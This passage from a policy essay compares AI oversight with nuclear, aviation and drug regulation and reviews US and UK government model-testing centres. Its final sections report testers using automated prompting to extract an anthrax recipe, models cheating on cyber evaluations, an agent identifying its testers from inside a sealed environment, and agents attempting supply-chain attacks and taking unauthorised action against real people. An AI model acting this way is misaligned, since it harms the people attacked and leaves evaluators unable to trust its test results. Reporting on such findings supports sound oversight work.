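In his introduction, the investigation's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Culture is unlikely to be the main explanation, because regulators in the American cases also deferred to industry. The commission's formal conclusions put more weight on institutions. It warned that renaming agencies or replacing individuals would solve nothing, and it proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator.

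### How the FAA delegated certification to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a much better reputation. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner itself. Federal law lets it delegate checks to qualified people, including employees of manufacturers such as Boeing. These employees, then called authorised representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules, while the manufacturer still pays their salaries.

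The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA instead delegated most of the aircraft's certification tasks to Boeing. Boeing had 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft.

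The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Most pilots did not know it existed. In October 2018, a false reading triggered the software more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after the same kind of failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

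The committee's investigators found that important information had stayed inside Boeing:

- In 2013, an authorised representative agreed with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because doing so would have meant more certification work and more pilot training.
- A representative raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but only within the company.
- A Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test.

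In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about rudder cables on the 737 MAX and another about lightning protection on the 787. This is the stronger kind of evidence for capture described in the first section.

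Government auditors later confirmed the report's central concern in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Their confirmation matters because the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and a reader might suspect partisan exaggeration. According to the Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that its limitations had contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing and the FAA had both pointed out that the aircraft complied with the regulations. That makes the case more worrying, because stricter obedience to the existing rules would not have helped. The Kemeny Commission had criticised the same confusion of compliance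 with safety forty years earlier.

Aviation would probably be less safe without the FAA. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, which no private auditor has the power to do. The grounding was still in force eighteen months later, and investigators found further safety problems during that time. However, the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, and it acted after the second only once China, the European Union and Canada had grounded the aircraft. Having several national regulators provided some protection against the failure of one. It might do the same for AI, if the other countries' regulators had enough information to disagree.

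Penalties did little to change Boeing's behaviour. In 2015, the company settled a series of earlier safety cases with the FAA for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The committee's staff compared this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. Even the full $36 million is less than 0.05 per cent of those profits. In the race models, fines that are small relative to the prize also do not deter anyone.

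### A randomised test of workplace inspections

We can't tell from these cases what would have happened under a different regulator, because they have no comparison group. The best example of a study with one comes from ordinary workplaces, where California's safety agency chose some sites in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

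Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Such workplaces are more dangerous than average, so comparing them with uninspected ones can make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a factory that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector visits. If the agency picks workplaces by lottery, neither problem arises, and any large difference between the inspected and uninspected groups is probably due to the inspections.

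Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The larger fall in cost may mean that serious injuries fell the most, though a few expensive claims can greatly change the total. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or a firm's chances of survival, which counts against the claim that safety regulation must destroy jobs.

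The study measures the effect of one more inspection in a state that already had a regulator. The uninspected firms were subject to the same laws and knew that an inspector might come, so the agency's total effect may well be larger.

The result may not carry over to rare catastrophes. A factory inspector can recognise an unguarded machine and order the owner to fix it, but nobody yet has an equally dependable list of things to look for in a frontier model. A good record on frequent harms may also be weak evidence of safety from rare ones. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA announced that the passenger death rate on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in twenty years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

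Nobody could repeat the experiment for catastrophes. In the invented example in the first section, an oversight body lowered the ten-year risk from 4.5% to 3.0%. A researcher would need about 2,500 ten-year histories with the body and 2,500 without it to detect that difference by the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power). We will have only one history, so evidence about an AI regulator will have to come from intermediate results, such as whether its staff find flaws that developers missed.

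### What international nuclear inspectors can check

Because a national regulator has no authority over developers abroad, many proposals use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

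Safeguards start with bookkeeping. For each site, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A large positive result may mean that somebody has diverted material. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% could lose ten times that amount without the loss showing up in its accounts. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices. They visit routinely and can call for a special inspection when they don't have enough information.

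This works best for material that a state has declared. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and later of Iran's nuclear work, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, but it is voluntary, so the states of most concern can refuse it. The IAEA cannot force its way into a site or punish a government. It can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

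The IAEA publishes safety standards but leaves the licensing and supervision of power stations to national authorities, so it is also not a safety regulator in the sense that the NRC is. Its inspectors could have confirmed that no plutonium was missing from Fukushima, but they had no power to make TEPCO protect its generators.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the more detailed proposals. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers. An International AI Agency would then monitor the national systems and eventually inspect data centres. Only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced AI chips, so access to chips would have the same role as access to nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

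Chips make the comparison plausible. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He expects frontier training to need huge data centres that only five to ten companies can afford. Auditors could check these centres partly at a distance, by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

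The differences are still large:

| What inspectors rely on | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Kilograms of uranium or plutonium | Chips and computation, which track capability only loosely |
| Physical traces | Radiation and particles in the environment | Large buildings and heavy power use, but no radiation from the chips |
| Difficulty of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it without training it again |
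| Who holds it | Mostly governments and licensed utilities | Mostly private companies |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the first of these differences its main objection. Nuclear safeguards depend on measurable quantities, and an AI agency without an equivalent would copy the IAEA's form without its source of knowledge. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites. This concession is serious because of the problems with compute thresholds described in the first section.

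Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those discussing an IAEA for AI stressed its limitations. Some works were more hopeful, including an analysis of arms control which concluded that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. Hatz defends the analogy, arguing that it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

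*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more confident, and describes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI controls. They are good precedents for verification but weaker ones for enforcement, particularly the nuclear treaty. Its inspections fall mainly on states without the bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would instead have to inspect the leading countries, because the most dangerous models would probably appear in the United States or China first. Withholding chips might persuade an importing country to accept inspectors, but it gives the United States, whose export controls the scheme builds on, little reason to accept them itself.

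Belfield's proposed agency would also promote AI research and share its benefits while monitoring compliance. The IAEA has a similar double mandate, which may be necessary to persuade poorer countries to join. But combining the two roles recreates the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Putting promotion and inspection in separate bodies under the same treaty would avoid that conflict and still give poorer countries a reason to join.

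### Learning from accidents

Nuclear and aviation regulators learned much of what they know from accidents. The National Diet of Japan's investigators criticised Japan for revising its nuclear laws only as stopgaps after accidents, leaving predictable risks unaddressed. Learning this way is tolerable when each accident is limited. The two 737 MAX crashes were terrible, but the airlines, regulators and courts that had to respond survived. If the first serious AI accident were a global catastrophe, there might be no chance to correct the rules afterwards.

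A regulator could learn from smaller incidents instead. One proposal that Hatz reviewed is for AI developers to decide in advance which events they must report, as nuclear operators and airlines do. This would help, but the Davis-Besse incident was such a warning, and it did no good because nobody passed it on. Smaller incidents may also fail to reveal the danger. A faulty part has repeated chances to fail in a minor way over an airline's many thousands of flights, while a model's most dangerous behaviour might not appear until the model had the ability and the opportunity to do great damage.

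The older regulators also had time. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth variation on that design. After fifty years, engineers understood most of the aircraft very well, and the fatal flaw was in a new piece of software. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 because of problems with a new kind of battery. The FAA's method depended on separating the new parts of a design from the familiar ones and concentrating on them, and the agency sometimes got this wrong even though aircraft changed slowly. Developers now replace frontier models within months and often cannot say in advance what a new one will be able to do, so an AI regulator would have very few familiar parts that it could examine less closely.

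## The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 and the comparison with drug approval

The first detailed proposals for an AI regulator gave it the power to license, the strongest power that nuclear and aviation regulators have. Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train, use or release a model until a public body approves. Many supporters pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

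### What the proposals of 2023 would have licensed

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) says the agency could be American or global. How to measure capabilities remained undecided, but the law firm Pillsbury mentions one possible test, whether a program could help create new biological agents. Another witness, the New York University professor Gary Marcus, wanted developers to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, as drug companies do.

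That July, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a fuller plan. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Developers, outside experts and consumer representatives work out how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what to do about the results.
- **Visibility.** Reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers let the regulator know what developers are doing.
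- **Compliance.** The government makes developers follow the standards, using anything from voluntary certificates to fines or a licence.

A licence is the most demanding form of compliance, and it depends on the other two blocks, standards and visibility. Officials need standards to judge applications against, and they need visibility to notice developers who don't apply. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work, and only if other approaches looked inadequate. They doubted that the models of 2023 met that condition.

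In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, announced a framework for an AI law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example of what would need a licence. The senators combined licensing with liability. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains that the licensing body could audit applicants and that people harmed by AI could sue the companies.

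Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in July 2023 that would require dominant online platforms, including some AI companies, to hold licenses. The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers the licence | Who grants it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | Capabilities above a level still to be set | A new US or global agency | Any effort above that level |
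| Anderljung and colleagues | A general-purpose model that could be severely dangerous, perhaps identified at first by its training computation | Left open | Wide release, and possibly training |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | An advanced general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk uses | A new independent oversight body | Companies that deploy such models |
| Warren and Graham | Numbers of users and sales above set levels | An office in a new digital commission | The company's operation as a platform |

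The trigger determines how early a regulator can act. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test, and it can count users only after release. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT, so a rule based on market size would have missed it.

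Anderljung and colleagues wanted to consider licensing the development of models as well as their release, because a model can do harm before the public sees it if thieves steal it or staff are already using it. They cited American rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before a test flight, and for laboratories holding dangerous pathogens, which must register and accept inspections.

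### How the FDA approves a medicine

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has written a history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the agency's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. New medicines go through this process in stages.

1. The company tests the molecule on animals. Before it can start trials on people, the molecule needs a status called Investigational New Drug from the FDA.
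2. In Phase I trials, researchers look for basic toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers.
3. In Phase II and III trials, they give the drug to people with the disease to find out whether it is safe and whether it works.
4. The company submits a very large file of evidence, and the FDA approves or refuses the drug.
5. After approval, the FDA can require more trials. It also collects reports of harm, inspects factories, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

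The FDA's veto and the tests it requires strengthen each other. To win approval, companies usually have to gather more evidence than they would for their own purposes. Most of the cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's decision. A company also expects to submit other drugs later, and a reputation for honest work may get them approved sooner.

Congress gave the FDA these powers gradually, mostly after disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how, in 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its taste, look and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked.

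Drug approval is slow compared with AI development. Guha and colleagues report that the median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, even after reviews had become much faster. Researchers suspected that the FDA had shortened reviews partly by relying on less evidence.

### One model's path through approval

*Certified Safe*, which came out of a summer research fellowship at the University of Chicago, sets out similar stages for frontier AI, although it is based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft. Suppose a company called Larkspur plans to train a model with ten times the computation it used for its last one.

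Larkspur is above the compute threshold, so it applies for a training authorisation before it starts training. It describes the model, gives a timetable and forecasts what the model will be able to do as training proceeds. The regulator checks the safety measures and the protection against theft, then lets training begin.

The regulator monitors progress during training. Suppose that halfway through, the model is much better at virology than Larkspur forecast. By now the regulator and Larkspur are drawing up a "certification basis", which lists everything Larkspur has to demonstrate before release. They add a requirement that the model not help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Larkspur then proposes an experiment for each item on the list.

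After training, Larkspur runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. Suppose testers try 30,000 times to get forbidden help with viruses and fail every time. If the true success rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the usual conclusion is that the rate is probably lower than that 1 in 10,000. But if attackers make a million attempts a year, a rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still let almost 100 of them succeed. The calculation also assumes that attackers behave like the testers, but an attacker who finds a method that works will probably repeat it and share it.

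If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a "deployment card" listing the conditions under which Larkspur may offer the model and the safety measures Larkspur must maintain. Three months later, a customer trains the model further on its own data and connects it to laboratory software. The model is now more capable than the one the regulator approved, and somebody has to decide whether it needs a new approval.

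The FDA already faces the problem of updates after approval with medical devices that use AI, of which it had approved 950 by August 2024. Guha and colleagues describe its experiments with plans that let one approval cover limited future updates, but not a change in the type of patient. This is manageable for a device that only reads X-rays, but officials can't easily tell which changes to a general-purpose model are minor, because its uses have no fixed limit.

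The certification basis is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Nobody tests for a danger that isn't on the list, and the company knows more than the regulator about what the list should include. Boeing took advantage of a similar gap when it did not present MCAS as a new function. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that a developer might use a finished model internally without permission. In the example, Larkspur's engineers could use the model while the regulator was still checking the virus experiments.

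The training authorisation has no equivalent in drug approval. When the FDA decides whether human trials may start, the molecule exists and the company has tested it on animals. An AI regulator would have to decide before the model exists, using a forecast, and the forecast in the example was wrong.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell argue mainly that drug approval works because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. The FDA regulates a molecule that is the same in every pill, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. Researchers also know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have good ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it occurs. Catastrophic risks from AI have no established indicators of this kind.

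Testers may look only for failures that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests regulators used before the 2008 financial crisis. The tests were supposed to show whether financial institutions could survive bad conditions, but they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug companies also find it difficult to avoid the FDA, because insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments and doctors control who receives them. AI has no equivalent professions or payment systems yet. Unreleased models also pose a risk that failed drugs usually don't, because they are still worth stealing.

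Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. The patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually also the person it might cure, so the FDA can weigh the patient's risk against the possible benefit. With a dangerous AI model, the developer and its customers get most of the early benefits, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. This is a reason to control such models more strictly than medicines, even though the other differences make control harder.

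Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug testing methods and the FDA's powers developed together over most of a century, and regulators might learn from lighter AI rules what a stricter system needs. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning is a poor plan for the most severe risks.

### Are the tests good enough for a licence?

Guha and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot set general safety standards for a technology that has no particular purpose. A crash test imitates common road accidents, but nobody can list all the situations in which people will use a general-purpose model. They also doubt that licensing models is the best way to prevent some disasters. In their comparison, Wikipedia gave much the same pointers to pandemic pathogens as the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so they suggest controlling laboratories and materials. That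 comparison does not show what current models add, but the point about materials is still sound, and Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

Supporters can reply that licensing could begin with requirements officials can check now, rather than with a verdict on whether a model is safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to train could require protection against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment. These requirements would reduce the danger of theft, but they would not show whether Larkspur's model should go on sale.

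The disagreement over release decisions is mostly about what a regulator should do when tests can't show whether a model is safe. The licence becomes a ban if the regulator refuses all such models, and adds little if it approves them. *Certified Safe* accepts that reliable experiments do not yet exist for many requirements, and makes better evaluation one of its urgent recommendations. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* questions the idea of a model "proven safe" and prefers voluntary testing. It also argues that a government veto over tools that produce speech looks like unconstitutional censorship. That objection seems much stronger against rules on what a model may say than against a duty to protect it from theft.

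An approval based on weak tests may do more harm than good if people trust it. Suppose one in ten submitted models is dangerous, and the regulator catches half of these without rejecting any safe ones. About one in nineteen approved models is then dangerous. That is better than one in ten, but the public and the developers may assume that every approved model is safe.

The obvious remedy is to keep checking products after approval, but the FDA does this imperfectly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, in which companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised five years after approval. The right to sue in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework is another safeguard, though mainly against ordinary harms.

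### Incumbents and regulatory capture

Critics also worry that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market is about $1.1 billion. An AI licence might cost far less and still put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If an application cost $20 million, it would add a fifth to the cost of a $100 million training run, but it would be twice the budget of a company that planned to spend $10 million.

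A compute threshold could exempt smaller companies from licensing, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small developers that still need a licence. The threshold works as long as models trained with little compute are much less capable than those trained with more. As algorithms improve, the regulator has to choose between lowering the threshold, which burdens small companies, and leaving it alone, which allows capable models to be developed without a licence.

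Licensing is easier when the industry is concentrated, but many critics fear that concentration. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on having few enough companies for officials to watch. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because many users would depend on the same few systems. They would put more effort into defences that work no matter who has the technology.

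A licence can also make regulatory capture more rewarding, since one decision may open a market or keep a competitor out. Guha and colleagues cite research on American health care linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would require occupational licences. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may have to learn about a technology from the companies that make it and gradually adopt those companies' view of what is reasonable, or may hope to work for them later.

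Anderljung and colleagues recommend waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry, rotation of staff, independent experts and a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. These measures would limit the influence of personal ties but would not do much about a lack of expertise, which probably matters more for AI. Investigators thought a lack of expertise had led to the capture of Japan's nuclear regulator.

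Approval powers also give the regulator some leverage. A drug company with products still in development has reason not to mislead the FDA too often, because it will need the agency's approval again. Frontier developers, which release new models every few months, would be in a similar position. A captured regulator would do extra harm mainly by misleading people who rely on its approval or by shutting out safer competitors, because without licensing, companies already approve their own models.

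### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A national licence might push AI work into countries without one. Guha and colleagues think evasion would be particularly hard to stop, and give the example of US export controls on chips. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just below the limit.

The history of drug regulation is more encouraging. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States, and that Europe then moved towards the American standard. A large market can persuade foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, but this doesn't affect AI models that nobody plans to sell in that market. A foreign government that develops a model for its own use doesn't need American customers, and an accident with that model could still harm Americans. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international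 rules matter more for AI than for drugs.

Open-weight models pose a different problem, because licensing cannot cover everyone who can download and modify them. Anderljung and colleagues recall that in 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and that within a week other people had posted them online. Soon afterwards, researchers at Stanford adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600.

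Licensing can still reach the original developer before it publishes a model's weights. Training a frontier model takes so much hardware that the supplier may notice, and a regulator could require a licence at that point. Since nobody can recall published weights, the regulator would have reason to demand stronger evidence for open release than for a service that the developer can switch off. Restricting open release would have drawbacks, since Guha and colleagues argue that openness helps outsiders find flaws. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, though they would hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until there was a safe way to release them. Licensing would not cover models that are already public.

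### Registration as a lighter alternative

Some of these problems are smaller if developers only have to tell the government what they have built. In July 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national registry for frontier models. Hadfield still recommends it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026).

Under Hadfield's proposal, a developer would have to disclose a frontier model's size, the computation and data used to train it, the tests run on it, and what the developer knew about its capabilities and risks before offering it in the country. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential and use it to build its staff's expertise and decide what further rules were needed. The original threshold was just above GPT-4 because officials knew little about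 models beyond that point, though Hadfield did not claim that danger began there.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a person is allowed to work. Buyers would then share the work of enforcement, and the requirement would affect foreign developers that want American customers. If the registry learned of a serious danger, it could suspend a model's registration, and lawful buyers would have to stop using the model.

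The power to suspend makes registration similar to a licence, except that the developer may proceed unless officials object. The table applies the five questions about oversight capacity to both registration and licensing.

| Question | Licence before training and release | Registration with suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The developer has to provide evidence before it acts | The developer reports before sale, so a model used only inside the company may never appear |
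| Expertise | Staff have to judge every model | Staff have to understand every report, but reach a verdict only when they suspect danger |
| Legal power | The work is illegal until officials agree | The work is legal until officials stop it |
| Independence | Companies have a reason to press for every approval | There are fewer decisions, but suspending a popular model would provoke strong resistance |
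| Speed | A slow regulator delays the developer | A slow regulator leaves a dangerous model in use |

Guha and colleagues are also doubtful about registration, because officials would need to verify what developers say and a broad rule could overwhelm them with paperwork. One website already hosted more than 120,000 models when the paper was written. The paper cites the US registry of clinical trials, where almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules and officials avoided imposing penalties. A narrow threshold would reduce the number of AI registrations, and the duty on buyers might improve compliance, but neither would show whether a developer had told the truth about its tests.

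Registration seems the better place to start if the main problem is ignorance, because it would produce some of the knowledge a licensing agency needs. But it is a weak defence against a model that becomes dangerous during training or that its developer never sells.

### Who has changed position

Altman has changed his position the most. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Blumenthal and Hawley kept their position and introduced a bill in 2025 to require testing before deployment.

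The White House changed direction twice in a few months. In March 2026, it advised Congress against creating any new body to regulate AI. In May, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models should perhaps reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. The Hoover Institution notes that the executive order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme and ruled out reading it as compulsory licensing. The idea returned in Congress later in 2026 with the MONITOR Act, a bill that would require approval before an advanced model is released.

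Cuéllar co-wrote both the registry proposal and the critical study by Guha and colleagues. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the study warns mainly against adopting rules before anyone has checked that they can work, and the registry is meant to gather the information needed for that check.

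## Government testing centres in the United States and Britain

A registry like Hadfield's is only useful if officials can understand what developers send them. Government testing centres in the United States and Britain already employ people who can. The American centre, in the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British centre is the AI Security Institute. Both need developers to give them access, so their record is evidence of what a public body can do with expertise and almost no legal power.

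### How a government tests a model before release

At a summit that Britain hosted in 2023, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed that partner governments could evaluate their models before release. Tech Monitor notes that the agreement was non-binding. Developers have since made separate voluntary arrangements with the two centres. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

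The developer then gives the testers an early version of the model. In 2025, for example, the British institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have sometimes given government staff deep access to their systems, which lets them do more than type questions into a chatbot, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. But the British testers don't learn how developers train their leading models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star.

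Testers measure what a model can do, for example by giving it a simulated company network to break into. They try to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests. They also look for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging safety research. In one session that The Star describes, four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

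The centres' staff send their results to the developer and share some of them with security agencies. They publish part of their work and keep much of it private. The developer is not required to respond, so it can fix any flaws they found, restrict the model or release it unchanged.

### Do developers change anything?

Xander Davies, who leads a team of testers at the British institute, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

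In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described how the two centres had helped them strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used these flaws to take over the systems the agent was working on. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

This is evidence of strength by the standard in the first section. But OpenAI could make the repair quickly, in the software around the model, and had strong commercial reasons to do so. We can learn little from this case about what a developer would do if the testers found a problem that took six months to fix.

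The effect of other tests is unknown. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model because of this finding. Changing how a model tends to behave is usually harder than closing a security hole, so such a change would be stronger evidence of the institute's influence.

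Timing can also make a test look more influential than it was. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The published findings came too late to influence Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, though the company may have seen the results privately before then.

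### What a test can miss

Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This shows that the model could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. If the attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

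A failure to find a dangerous ability is even harder to interpret. As with Larkspur's virus experiments, attackers can make many more attempts than testers. Standard tests also limit how much computation a model can use, and the AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit changes which tasks the model can solve. A finding of no dangerous capability therefore depends partly on how many attempts the testers made and how much computation they allowed.

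Models can also undermine the test. In July 2026, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Three months earlier, it had put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and taken some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still worked out the institute's name and who one of the human operators was. A model that can do this might also behave better because it knows a government is watching.

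Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute changed the security of its tests and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing failure. But if one of the best-funded government testers can lose control of a test, a smaller, less experienced centre probably can too.

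### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Its head, Elizabeth Kelly, said at a conference in April 2024 that it would eventually test all AI applications before public release (Hoover Institution, 2024), but it never got the power to require such tests. In late 2024, it and the British institute published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers had given the institutes access before release, but both models were already on sale when the reports came out.

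In February 2025, the new Trump administration seemed likely to dismantle the institute. Staff at NIST were preparing for 497 job losses, according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive. The institute survived, but the administration renamed it CAISI that year and shifted its focus from safety to innovation, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

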